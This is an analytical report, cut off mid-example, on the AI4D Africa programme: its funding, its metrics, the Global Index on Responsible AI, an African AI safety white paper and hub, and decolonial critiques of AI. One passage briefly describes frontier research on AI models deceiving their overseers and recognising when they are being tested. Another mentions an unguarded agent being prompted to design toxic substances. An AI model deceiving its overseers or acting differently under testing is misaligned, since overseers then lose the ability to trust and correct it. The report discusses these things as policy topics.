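# AI4D Africa's responsible-AI framing and frontier AI safety agendas

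## What AI4D Africa is and how it expects its funding to work

The Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D Africa) programme pays African universities, think tanks and innovators to research artificial intelligence, build applications for local problems and advise governments on policy. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a state corporation that funds research on the problems of developing countries, started it in 2020 with the Swedish International Development Cooperation Agency (Sida). A larger successor, called AI4D, followed in 2024. The United Kingdom is its main funder, and it covers Asia as well as Africa.

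Both phases work towards "responsible AI". IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* defines this as designing, developing and deploying AI so that it is safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable. The risks it names are bias and structural inequality, gender imbalance, lost jobs and oppressive government surveillance. Most of these are present harms, meaning damage that deployed AI systems already do.

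### The two phases and their money

In 2018 IDRC published a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Development*, which set out a research agenda for ethical AI in the Global South. IDRC still named that paper as the basis of its approach in *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023), a call for bids to evaluate the programme.

AI4D Africa had CAD 20 million in funding from IDRC and Sida and divided its work into policy, innovation and talent. For policy, it funded two English-language research centres and one French-language network. For innovation, it funded five pan-African research networks (on farming, climate, education, gender, and sexual and maternal health) and gave small grants to young businesses and community organisations. For talent, it funded three laboratories at public universities and scholarships for doctoral students and early-career academics. IDRC credits this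 phase with nearly 100 locally led innovations.

The next phase is a partnership between IDRC and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). It runs from April 2024 to March 2029 and is worth £63.6 million, including £53 million from the UK, according to the FCDO's first annual review of the programme, *AI for Development* (2025). The budget grew over time. AI4D dates a £38 million partnership to 2023 and a £20 million extension into the Indo-Pacific to 2024, which together come to slightly less than the total in the review. The new phase also took in work that IDRC had been funding separately, including a feminist AI research network, a global health programme and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which measures responsible-AI activity country by country. By spring 2025 the partnership had 12 university laboratories in 11 African countries, with IDRC alone providing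 the funding in two of those countries. In February 2026 the UK government (2026) announced a computing hub for African innovators at the University of Cape Town.

Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, reports a 56 per cent cut in the FCDO's bilateral aid to Africa from 2024/25 levels and finds that digital development is not among the department's current spending priorities. Vota still lists AI4D as a £53 million commitment to 2029. The latest published review score Vota could cite in September 2026 was an A+, the same grade as in the April 2025 review.

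### The Bletchley Park announcement and frontier AI safety

The two governments announced their partnership around the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although AI for development was not the summit's main subject. The partnership was part of a wider package with the Gates Foundation and the United States, which IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* valued at CAD 130 million over five years.

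That subject was frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI safety is the research and policy aimed at severe risks from such models. One worry is large-scale misuse, in which a model might enable someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid's computers. Another is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The worst cases are called catastrophic risks, meaning possible harms on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Much of the field's reasoning therefore concerns harms that have not happened yet. Its researchers argue that waiting to learn from such harms would be too dangerous, and critics reply that their likelihood is very hard to estimate.

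The field's basic tool is the model evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks such as exploiting a software flaw, troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or working for hours without supervision, and record how far it gets. Companies tie the results to safety frameworks, in which they commit to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a stated capability threshold. AI safety institutes, usually government-backed, run their own tests; Britain launched one at the time of the summit and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. These institutes lead the field alongside independent evaluators, academics and the companies that build the models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest the field has to a shared scientific account. Its 2026 edition drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory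 panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to a release in Vietnam Investment Review (2026).

At Bletchley, the UK government said it wanted AI4D to bring AI's benefits to 700 million speakers of 46 African languages, create or expand at least eight university laboratories, help at least ten countries write sound regulation, and make at least five African countries influential in the global debate on AI.

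### From grants to outcomes

A theory of change is a funder's written account of how its spending should lead, through outputs and outcomes, to a goal, and of what must be true for that to happen. IDRC's 2023 call for bids listed AI4D Africa's theory of change among the files that evaluators would receive, but did not describe its content. The proposed evaluation questions give a rough idea of the reasoning. IDRC wanted to know how well the programme was placed to strengthen African AI "ecosystems" through policy research, innovation and training, whether grantees influenced policy, and how well the work served women's leadership and the continent's linguistic diversity.

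In early 2024 IDRC commissioned the consultancy Genesis Analytics to evaluate AI4D Africa and inform the design of its successor. According to the FCDO's summary of the lessons, the programme needed to connect its grantees better with one another, companies and public bodies, and to put responsible AI principles into practice. In response, IDRC funded coordination among the laboratories and policy hubs and introduced a mentoring scheme for innovators.

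The published theory of change for the FCDO phase starts with IDRC's grants. By spring 2025, 34 projects had joined the portfolio, 15 of them from AI4D Africa. The grants should produce six outputs, which should lead to two outcomes. First, governments and international bodies should enact responsible AI policies and regulations that reflect local perspectives and keep harm low. Second, AI applications with proven value for development should grow to an appropriate scale. Together, these outcomes should achieve the final goal of a responsible AI ecosystem that leaves nobody out and improves people's lives, first in Africa and then elsewhere.

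The FCDO gives each output a weight in the programme's overall score. The weights and selected results up to March 2025 are as follows.

| Output | Weight | Results (target in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers bring evidence into policy | 23% | 66 instances of policymakers taking part in research (20); 11 policies or regulations informed (11) |
| Evidence on governance and on AI's social effects | 23% | 19 working papers and conference papers (10) |
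| Inclusive, locally built data | 13% | 6 new or improved datasets (3); 513 downloads (400) |
| Laboratories, networks and skills | 23% | 28 laboratories and networks (25); 19 graduate students supported (10) |
| Responsible AI applications | 18% | 57 in global health (47) |
| Support for scaling proven applications | 0% | 1 application supported (no target) |

Policy work has 46 per cent of the weight, so AI4D in its early years is largely an effort to influence governments. Scaling is half of the programme's promised work but has no weight, because IDRC expected nothing to be ready to scale in the first year.

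The overall grade of A+, meaning better than expected, should be read with some caution. The FCDO's programme lead and manager wrote the review, and a colleague from the same team checked it. Several targets were clearly too low. For example, outsiders sought the expertise of African institutions 67 times against a target of 20, and the review recommends more realistic milestones. The programme had spent only about £6.5 million of the British money. Nearly all the output figures count activity (meetings, papers, datasets and students). That is normal for a first year, but whether this activity improves lives remains untested.

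The outcome figures are even less informative so far. FCDO staff explain that they set baselines instead of milestones in this first year, but they then report milestones identical to the results, at 1,100 people reached and £950,000 of extra funding. The 1,100 people used innovations from AI4D Africa, so they belong to the earlier phase. The baseline of one scaled application, a Jacaranda Health system that sorts incoming health messages by urgency, also comes from AI4D Africa.

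### The assumptions that carry the weight

The review lists ten assumptions. Some are hard to dispute, for instance that new AI technologies will keep appearing. Most of the argument depends on four others.

AI4D's most distinctive assumption is that projects are more effective when Southern organisations lead them. The case for this is partly practical. BESHTE, a chatbot from the University of Embu in Kenya, gives young people information about HIV testing in English, Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang, and about 500 students have used it. A team in London or Ottawa would probably not have thought to include Sheng. HealthAI, another partner, studied the needs of researchers and innovators in one of the programme's health networks and concluded that top-down AI systems often miss local priorities. But people inside the network stand to benefit from that conclusion, and the FCDO does not compare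 Southern-led projects with similar foreign-led ones. The assumption is plausible, but AI4D is not collecting the evidence needed to test it.

AI4D also assumes that policies backed by good local evidence will lead to a more responsible and inclusive AI ecosystem, but the index it supports gives reason for doubt. The first takeaway in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024) is that AI governance "does not translate into responsible AI". African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026) reports similar findings from the 2026 edition. Of the 170 African cases in which a policy framework covers one of the index's topics, only 21 per cent are legally enforceable. African countries have implemented about a fifth of their frameworks on ethics and sustainability, compared with about 66 per cent of those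 on labour and skills. Governments seem more willing to implement policies that promise jobs than policies that restrict what governments can do.

The programme's international ambitions depend on an audience abroad for research from the Global South, and there is decent evidence that one exists. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI, and IDRC reports that three of them are AI4D research partners. The appointments show demand for these researchers, but any effect they have on decisions will take longer to see.

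Finally, the theory of change assumes that AI's continued relevance will attract more money from funders and governments. That assumption looked safe in 2023. Interest in AI has grown since then, but the US aid agency USAID, a partner in the original announcement, has largely dropped out, and British aid to Africa has fallen steeply.

### From a grant to an index score: Kenya

Kenya is an example of how the policy half of the theory should work. In AI4D Africa's first year, IDRC chose its policy partners by open competition and gave them grants of CAD 300,000 to CAD 1.2 million, according to IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*. The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law at Strathmore University in Kenya received one of the grants and became the hub for Eastern Africa. The centre's early research included a study of African AI companies and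 projects, which found that women make up 29 per cent of the continent's AI workforce.

The Kenyan hub continued into the FCDO phase. The FCDO reports that in the year to March 2025, AI4D grantees helped draft the national AI strategies of Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, as well as the African Union's continental strategy. The review does not name the Kenyan contributor, though it describes the hubs as deeply engaged in Kenyan policy. The index's researchers collect and score documents such as national strategies. Kenya scored 39.53 out of 100 in the July 2026 edition, which placed it third in Africa, behind Nigeria and Egypt, and slightly above the world average of about 35.

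So a Canadian grant can be traced to a country's score in the index, but it is unclear how much of the score is due to the grant. By 2026, 73 of the 135 countries in the index had a national AI policy or something equivalent, many of them without any help from AI4D, and Kenya might well have written its strategy anyway. Nigeria's case shows how many other things affect a score. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*, the index cites the country's 2025 national strategy for its commitment to AI literacy, but also praises its 2023 data protection law and a government scheme to train three million people in technical skills. The FCDO does not attribute the law or the scheme to AI4D.

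### What the Global Index on Responsible AI can show

AI4D judges its policy outcome by a single indicator, the number of countries in Africa and Asia that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the index. For the 2024 edition, researchers gathered evidence in 138 countries on 19 themes, and scored government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state actors on each theme from 0 to 100. The 2026 edition covers 135 countries, with one local expert in each. It has five dimensions (public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, trust and safety) and distinguishes more clearly between having a rule and carrying it out.

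That redesign makes the indicator hard to use. Nigeria scored 7.21 points and ranked 80th in 2024, according to Dataphyte, and scored 45.93 points and ranked 38th in 2026. Some of the increase is surely real, since the country adopted a strategy in between, but some may come from the new method. South Africa led the continent in 2024 with 27.16 points, as Pan African Visions (2024) reported, but is not among the six African countries above the world average in 2026. It could still have gained points, and would then count as a success under the indicator despite losing its lead. A count of "improved" countries means little until someone recalculates the older scores with the newer method.

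In the 2024 index, South Africa scored 3.26 for government frameworks and 68.53 for non-state actors. A funder that supports research centres and advocacy groups can therefore raise a country's score through its grantees' own activity, without any change in the law. Civil society engagement remains one of the index's pillars in the 2026 edition.

The index is not fully independent of AI4D's funders. IDRC helped pay for the 2024 edition, and IDRC and the FCDO funded the 2026 edition through a grant under AI4D itself. The think tank behind the index also runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI with IDRC and FCDO money, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026). The FCDO names that observatory among the partners whose work it expects to raise countries' scores. The same organisation is therefore helping to produce the result and measuring it, with the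 same funders supporting both. Some safeguards exist, since the indicators come from UNESCO and OECD principles and civil society organisations validated the framework. Africa's average score of 22, the lowest of any region, also does not suggest inflated scores. Still, a programme of this size would benefit from a second measure by an organisation it does not fund.

The index records laws, policies, their implementation, civil society work and enabling conditions, so a higher score would not show that harm has fallen. It does not count, for example, people wrongly denied a benefit by an algorithm. Kenya and Ghana both score above the world average, and the 2026 edition documents cases of "unacceptable-risk" AI in both.

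### Where harms, inclusion and local data enter

The policy outcome mentions present harms, specifically human rights violations and growing social and gender inequality for marginalised groups. Present harms also shape the research the programme asks for. AI4D's *Learning Agenda on the socio-economic and political impacts of AI in Africa* singles out automation that may hit lower-income workers hardest and systems that disadvantage vulnerable communities because of unrepresentative training data.

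IDRC's indicators include the number of women and people with disabilities among students and beneficiaries, the number of researchers trained in gender and disability issues, and the number of datasets on gender or disability. In the early results, 7 of the 19 students were women and none of the 19 had a disability. There were no datasets on gender or disability yet, though IDRC had set no first-year target for them. A scholarship scheme for students with disabilities was under way by the time of the review.

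The laboratories and scholarships are meant to build local capacity, and a separate output is devoted to local data. Datasets from the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana include images of diseased leaves from African crops and recordings of English in Ghanaian accents, which are useful for speech recognition that currently fails on those accents. The review refers to data ecosystems "built locally" and to relevant and inclusive datasets, but it does not use the term "data sovereignty", the ability of a people, community or state to decide how others collect, store, use and profit from its data. The word "sovereignty" appears only in the title of Senegal's minister for agriculture and food. The indicators count datasets and downloads but do not record who owns a dataset or who may refuse its use.

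None of the review's 23 output indicators or four outcome indicators concerns loss of control, the misuse of AI to cause mass harm, the testing of frontier models or any other aspect of catastrophic risk. The risk section covers programme management: African institutions' limited capacity to absorb money, Canadian research-security rules, safeguarding, and partners in conflict zones. But the indicators no longer cover everything the programme funds. IDRC and the FCDO have since used AI4D to fund an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, which grew out of an African white paper on the subject.

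## What AI4D's researchers count as an AI safety risk

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that preceded the Cape Town hub, gives the fullest account of what AI4D's researchers mean by AI safety. It describes a field that deals with the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier models. This definition covers present harms as well as catastrophic risks, and is much broader than the one most frontier AI safety researchers use.

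Samuel Segun and Rachel Adams work at the Global Center on AI Governance, the think tank behind the Global Index on Responsible AI. Their 23 co-authors include Matthew Smith of IDRC and researchers at African universities, Oxford and Cambridge. AI4D lists Segun and colleagues' paper as an output of its African Observatory on Responsible AI, so it comes from within the programme, though it does not state IDRC or FCDO policy.

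AI4D's researchers argue that although AI adoption may be lower in Africa, weak institutions and scarce resources could make the harm worse. They also worry that influential governments are focusing on the technical side of safety and may overlook the social and economic effects that African countries are most exposed to.

### African cases in an international framework

Segun and colleagues sort these risks into three classes from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, but change much of what the classes include. Malicious use is deliberate misuse of AI, malfunction is harm from a system's technical failings, and systemic risk comes from AI's wider effects on society.

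| Class | International AI Safety Report 2025 | Segun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | Threats to democracy and rights; manipulation of public opinion; foreign influence; militarisation, abuse and "loss of control"; cybercrime; harm to women and girls |
| Malfunction | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; bias |
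| Systemic risk | Jobs; unequal research capacity; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; environment |

One of the better-documented cases in the malicious use category is from Uganda, where police used Huawei's facial recognition technology after anti-government protests in 2020. The police said their cameras had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects. In Ghana, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation that had generated articles and comments to influence the presidential election. This is good evidence that the organisation tried to influence voters, but not that it had any effect on them.

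The evidence for the other election and conflict cases is weaker. Segun and colleagues write that AI-altered audio and social media bots inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, but they cite a BBC article whose headline is about misinformation over academic qualifications. They also claim that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened the Tigray war in Ethiopia, but one of their two sources is a BBC report whose headline is about Facebook's algorithms, which "supercharged" hate speech. Algorithms that promote hateful posts are also AI, but they call for different remedies from systems that fabricate such posts. The attacks they cite on health workers during Ebola outbreaks happened in 2018 and 2020, before generative AI was widely available. These examples make a good case that African societies are vulnerable to AI-generated propaganda, but a much weaker one that it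 has already changed an election or a war.

The clearest figures on malfunction come from outside Africa. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men. Research on maternal health in Southern Africa warns that AI tools could repeat existing biases because their data leave out culturally relevant practices. Power cuts could also interrupt AI systems that help with diagnosis, according to Segun and colleagues, so a model that passes every laboratory test can still fail in a clinic.

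Job loss is the main systemic risk. Kenya and Ghana have tried to attract outsourced office work from richer countries, and Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers there. The fear is that AI will remove this route to development just as African countries start to benefit from it. Segun and colleagues argue that automation makes it cheaper for companies in richer countries to replace workers abroad, and they expect women and people with little specialised training to be especially exposed. Their African example is the telecoms company MTN, whose Zigi chatbot handles customers' queries. They write that Zigi has affected the number of call-centre staff but do not say by how much, and one company's chatbot is weak evidence of a threat to the whole industry.

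The environmental cases are harder to attribute to AI. The Agbogbloshie dump in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste, and only 11 African countries have a national law, policy or regulation on it. Segun and colleagues expect demand for AI chips to add to the problem, but they do not estimate AI's share of it.

### What happens to loss of control

In their white paper, Segun and colleagues include existential risk in their definition and distinguish immediate risks from remote, potentially catastrophic ones. In a footnote, they define alignment as making an AI system's objectives and behaviour match human intentions, and mention the danger of deception as systems become more capable. But they hardly mention catastrophic risk when they discuss African risks.

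The passage headed "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control" is about weapons and armed groups. It covers the lack of rules for lethal autonomous weapons, drones that may kill civilians, and the risk that insurgents who raid army bases in Nigeria and Mali could capture AI-enabled equipment. It also discusses the Wagner Group, a Russian military contractor, and the use of open-source AI for propaganda by groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab. In nearly all these cases somebody controls the AI, and the danger comes from who that is or how they use it. Autonomous weapons are closer to the usual meaning of "loss of control" because they might carry out strikes that no person has approved, but even a drone that picks the wrong target is carrying out a commander's task.

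The International AI Safety Report, including its 2026 edition, uses "loss of control" as frontier safety researchers usually do, to mean AI systems escaping human direction. The report treats this as a malfunction because nobody has to intend it. Researchers who work on it study whether models deceive their overseers, recognise when they are being tested, or can act for long periods without help. Segun and colleagues discuss none of this. They cite Anthropic's 2025 research on "agentic misalignment", subtitled "How LLMs could be insider threats", only to support a remark about the unreliability of language models in a passage on education and local data.

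This choice is defensible, because a paper on Africa's distinctive risks has less to add on a danger that would affect every country. Segun and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier models pose universal risks. But they use the same words for a different problem, which makes it easy for an African official to conclude that the continent's agenda already covers loss of control.

The omission of biological weapons is harder to defend, since African health systems would have to deal with an outbreak wherever it began. Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI raised the subject at the paper's own launch webinar in September 2025. He had prompted an AI agent called Moremi Bio, without safety guardrails, to design toxic substances. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, Akogo concluded that language models have significant potential for misuse,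 including by people with little technical expertise, and said that waiting for a disaster before acting might leave no chance to act. A design on a computer is still some way from a working weapon, but this is research by someone in the African AI community on one of the central worries of frontier safety, and it fits the white paper's first class exactly.

### What the count of 11 countries can show

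Segun and colleagues use the 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI to show how little African countries are doing about safety. Of the 41 African countries it covered, 11 (26.8 per cent) had any evidence of activity on "safety, accuracy and reliability", and one project at a charity or university was enough to count. Only Kenya had all three of government frameworks, government actions and non-state initiatives.

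A count like this is only a rough measure of attention. Part of Kenya's evidence was a digital masterplan that called for more research and for a future AI plan to ensure that systems are safe. This statement of intent counted as much as a working inspection scheme would have. Researchers found no evidence in the other 30 countries, but that does not prove there was no activity.

The data are also old. Collection began in November 2021 and ended in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, before most governments had begun to treat AI safety as a separate policy area. The count therefore excludes the African Union's 2024 continental strategy, which calls for safety standards and an annual conference on AI safety, and South Africa's draft policy framework of the same year.

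The second edition covers November 2023 to September 2025, and the Global Center launched it in Geneva in July 2026 (Kuria 2026, *AI4D at AI for Good and Geneva AI Week 2026*). It uses different categories, and the centre's press release gives no African figure for safety, so the 26.8 per cent is best read as a description of the years before the summit. Safety and security is now one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance worldwide, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The centre is not satisfied with this growth because much of it concerns technical safeguards. Only 49 of the 135 countries have frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence, and the index's researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35.

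### The five proposals

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out. Segun and colleagues make five:

- Governments should base AI policy on human rights, with legal protection for the people most exposed to harm and a say for affected communities.
- Africa should have its own AI safety institute to test locally developed models, study risks in the region and represent African priorities abroad. It should also secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
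- Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people how AI works and how to recognise AI-generated misinformation.
- Researchers should build an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.
- The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years, which would publish a yearly report and negotiate collectively with technology companies.

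The institute is the proposal closest to frontier safety. When the paper appeared, Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes but had no institute of its own. The benchmarks would measure how accurately and fairly the warning system works in each language, not whether a frontier model's safeguards work in Hausa or Amharic.

The warning system also creates a surveillance risk that the white paper does not resolve. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time and alert communities, journalists and the authorities. The first risk the paper raises is that African governments will use AI to watch their opponents, and a tool that finds "incendiary narratives" in Oromo for peacebuilders could also find them for the security services. Much therefore depends on who runs the system and who receives its alerts.

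### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The hub opened the month after the white paper appeared, on 28 September 2025, according to Julius (2025) in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Adams leads it with Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town, who also co-wrote the paper. The funder, IDRC, describes the hub in *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* as the first AI4D laboratory dedicated to policy and governance.

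The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* lists four tasks, none of which is evaluating frontier models: training Africans to detect and deal with AI harms, developing governance frameworks and technical tools, involving communities in their design, and strengthening Africa's role in global rule-making. The tools are to include risk detection in several African languages.

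The Global Center on AI Governance says a multi-year grant from IDRC and the FCDO funds the hub, but does not give the amount. The £2.75 million (about CAD 5 million) in the same round of announcements is for a separate alliance that will test which AI tools work in development. The hub may get computing power through IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*, which provides CAD 8.4 million over three years to widen African researchers' access to computing. This could help the hub test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but testing closed models also requires access from the companies that own them.

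So far the hub's main research stream concerns harm to women and girls. Its researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to classify and register cases of gendered AI harm, such as abusive deepfakes. If the register is good, it will supply a body of checked African cases, which the white paper lacks.

Most of the rest is teaching, and much of it was still being planned when the university described it. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists honours courses (including one in technical AI safety), quarterly hackathons, and workshops on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. There are places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. A separate Cape Town fellowship on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and with people, is also meant to inform the hub's research. Manifund's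 *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* reports funding for six fellows at about $20,500 each and room for up to nine more.

### How broad "safety" should be

The hub's official definitions are narrower than the white paper's. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines safety as technical solutions that keep AI systems reliable and harmless, and security as defending those systems against attack. Neither definition easily covers Ugandan police cameras. If the cameras identify protesters accurately, they work as the police intended, and better engineering would only make them more effective.

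Segun had distinguished safety, which concerns whether a system behaves reliably, from ethics, which concerns whether the system and the society around it are just. But his account of safety also included labour exploitation, human rights and the environment. At a Cape Town webinar in June 2025, the bioethicist Jantina de Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge inside safety, because people may start to treat political problems as technical ones, according to EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025). Scott Timcke, a co-author of the white paper, said at its launch that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", and would rather redefine safety than abandon the term.

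In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) support a broad definition with a review of mostly peer-reviewed safety research. They found a great deal of work on practical problems in existing systems, such as making models resist manipulated inputs. They also argue that equating safety with existential risk could exclude researchers who come to the field by other routes, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general. The review is good evidence that people worried about extinction were never the only ones working on AI safety. It offers less support for the white paper, because making a model robust is an engineering problem, very different from electronic waste or outsourced jobs.

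Disagreement about what "safety" means also affects diplomacy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) criticises the UN secretary-general's call for countries to align their AI testing because it assumes they already agree on what safety is.

A broad definition makes it hard for the hub to choose what to work on. Segun and colleagues do not rank the risks they list by likelihood or severity, and a centre with places for 20 students cannot study election deepfakes, call-centre jobs, toxic waste and deceptive models equally well.

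## Data sovereignty, local capacity and the decolonial critique of AI

AI4D's emphasis on local expertise and data overlaps with the decolonial critique of AI, the argument that AI reproduces colonial relations of extraction, dependence and imposed knowledge, and that these relations must change. The critics go further than AI4D by objecting to the structure of the whole AI industry, and some see foreign-backed "AI for good" projects as part of the problem.

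### Extraction, dependence and imposed knowledge

The best-known charge is extraction. Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, call the mass collection of personal data "data colonialism". Where colonial powers seized land and resources, companies now record people's messages, journeys, purchases and work, and profit from the records. They mean "colonialism" literally, because they think data collection is preparing the way for a new stage of capitalism, as colonial plunder did for industry. Their theory applies equally to anyone with a phone in London or Lagos, so it explains little about Africa's particular position.

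*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) is more specific about who is harmed. It uses "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and identifies them in automated decisions, low-paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems, AI policy and international development. Data labellers, for example, often live in former colonies with weak labour protection, though the paper acknowledges that the work also provides income and flexibility.

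Their example of testing is less convincing. They write that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, and that it meant to use them later in Britain and the United States. But Kenya voted after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election, so its election cannot have been a test for either.

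In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) is mainly concerned with dependence. She argues that imported software crowds out local products and leaves Africans reliant on foreign companies. She cites a figure that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of its software, which shows reliance but not crowding out, since local firms might not have made similar products without the imports. Her better example is Branch and Tala, two lending apps popular in Kenya and headquartered in California. Such apps judge borrowers by their phone data, including browsing history and location, so the data, control over lending decisions and the profits can all leave the country.

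Imposed knowledge is harder to define. Birhane's clearest example is medical. Mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer in rich countries, but research she cites found them a poor fit for sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Even an AI system that read mammograms perfectly would therefore be poorly suited to the region.

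Adams (2025) makes all three charges in *The new empire of AI*. According to the University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), she argues that AI relies on minerals, data and cheap digital labour from poorer countries, deepens their economic dependence, and sorts people into categories much as colonial administrators did.

### Remedies and an objection

The critics disagree about what to do. Couldry and Mejias think one person deleting an app makes little difference, and want laws that limit how companies profit from personal data. They see the European Union's data protection law as an important challenge to the industry, but doubt that individual consent can work when companies combine many datasets to draw conclusions nobody agreed to.

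Birhane wants Africans to build AI around the needs of their own communities, and to ask who benefits before importing a system. She does not reject AI, or even Western AI, and praises a Kenyan-led model that detects disease in cassava plants. Mohamed and colleagues ask AI researchers to question their own assumptions as part of their technical work and to learn from people at the edges of the industry. Adams, interviewed on the podcast Conflict Tipping, discusses international regulation, training in poorer countries and stronger oversight bodies, and her remedies are the closest of the three to AI4D's.

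The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò rejects much of this way of thinking in *Against Decolonisation* (2022), a book about African thought and politics rather than AI. He supports decolonisation as the winning of political independence. He objects to the wider demand that former colonies rid themselves of ideas and institutions with colonial origins, arguing that it treats modern ideas as Western property and ignores what Africans have done with them. He criticises the novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, whom Mohamed and colleagues cite for the view that English should lose its privileged place in teaching.

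Táíwò's argument is a useful warning against assuming that a Kenyan developer who chooses an American AI model has been duped. It is less effective against complaints about pay, ownership and market power, which do not depend on where an idea came from. But those complaints are harder to explain as colonial, because European countries also rely heavily on American technology companies and did not come to do so through colonisation. Colonial history helps explain why African countries have less money and bargaining power, but ordinary competition policy may be a better guide to what they should do about it.

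### Shared people, shared words and programme design

Adams is the most direct link between the critique and AI4D. She heads the Global Center on AI Governance, and AI4D's *Rachel Adams* names her as principal investigator of the programme's African Observatory on Responsible AI. The connection predates her book. Research ICT Africa's *Decolonising AI* (2022) records that she gave a talk on decolonising AI in March 2022, while she was leading the Global Index on Responsible AI.

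AI4D Africa also commissioned a study of the future from the School of International Futures, a British non-profit. *The future of AI in Africa* (Karuri-Sebina, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) describes how four young African researchers reviewed the literature, looked for emerging trends and wrote scenarios with other participants. The project held online workshops in the second half of 2022 and an in-person workshop in Dakar. Fifteen AI4D organisations then agreed on a vision of a healthy, peaceful Africa and worked backwards to identify the steps it would require.

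The four scenarios look about 25 years ahead:

- In *Another Green World*, rural technology hubs and cooperatives turn villages into leaders of innovation.
- In *Centre of the Pendulum*, people in 2050 fight over whether African identity is communal or a matter of individual choice, and technology companies exploit the quarrel.
- In *Playing the Power Tune*, data literacy is common, leadership is decentralised, and citizens take part in decisions through a game about data and AI.
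- In *From Africa, With Africa and for Africa*, African experts build AI on indigenous knowledge and export it.

Data sovereignty is one of the study's six main recommendations. Karuri-Sebina and colleagues say it would help Africans share in AI's benefits and prevent "digital extraction", a phrase very close to the critics' language. They describe current AI as "narrow", meaning built for specific tasks, although general-purpose models were already in wide use by 2024. None of the study's scenarios deals with AI that escapes human control.

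This is good evidence that people and ideas move between the critique and AI4D, but not that the critique shaped the programme's design. IDRC traces its approach to its own 2018 white paper, which came two years before the papers by Birhane and by Mohamed and colleagues. The foresight study came early enough to influence the phase that began in 2024, but the FCDO's indicators for that phase leave out data ownership.

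The Global Index on Responsible AI departs from the decolonial critique because its indicators draw partly on the OECD's AI principles. Mohamed and colleagues cite those principles as a case where developing countries' interests may lose out. AI4D therefore judges its policy work partly by a standard questioned in one of the critique's main texts. A programme built on the critique would probably have started by asking African communities what to measure.

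### Who controls a Dholuo dataset

Suppose that students in western Kenya record their neighbours speaking Dholuo, the language of the Luo people, and an American company later wants the recordings for a voice assistant. The first half of this example is close to a real case. Maseno University began using the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) for Dholuo datasets in 2025, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. CIPIT, AI4D's policy hub at Strathmore University, helped draft the licence. This connects NOODL to an AI4D grantee but does not show that AI4D paid for the licence.

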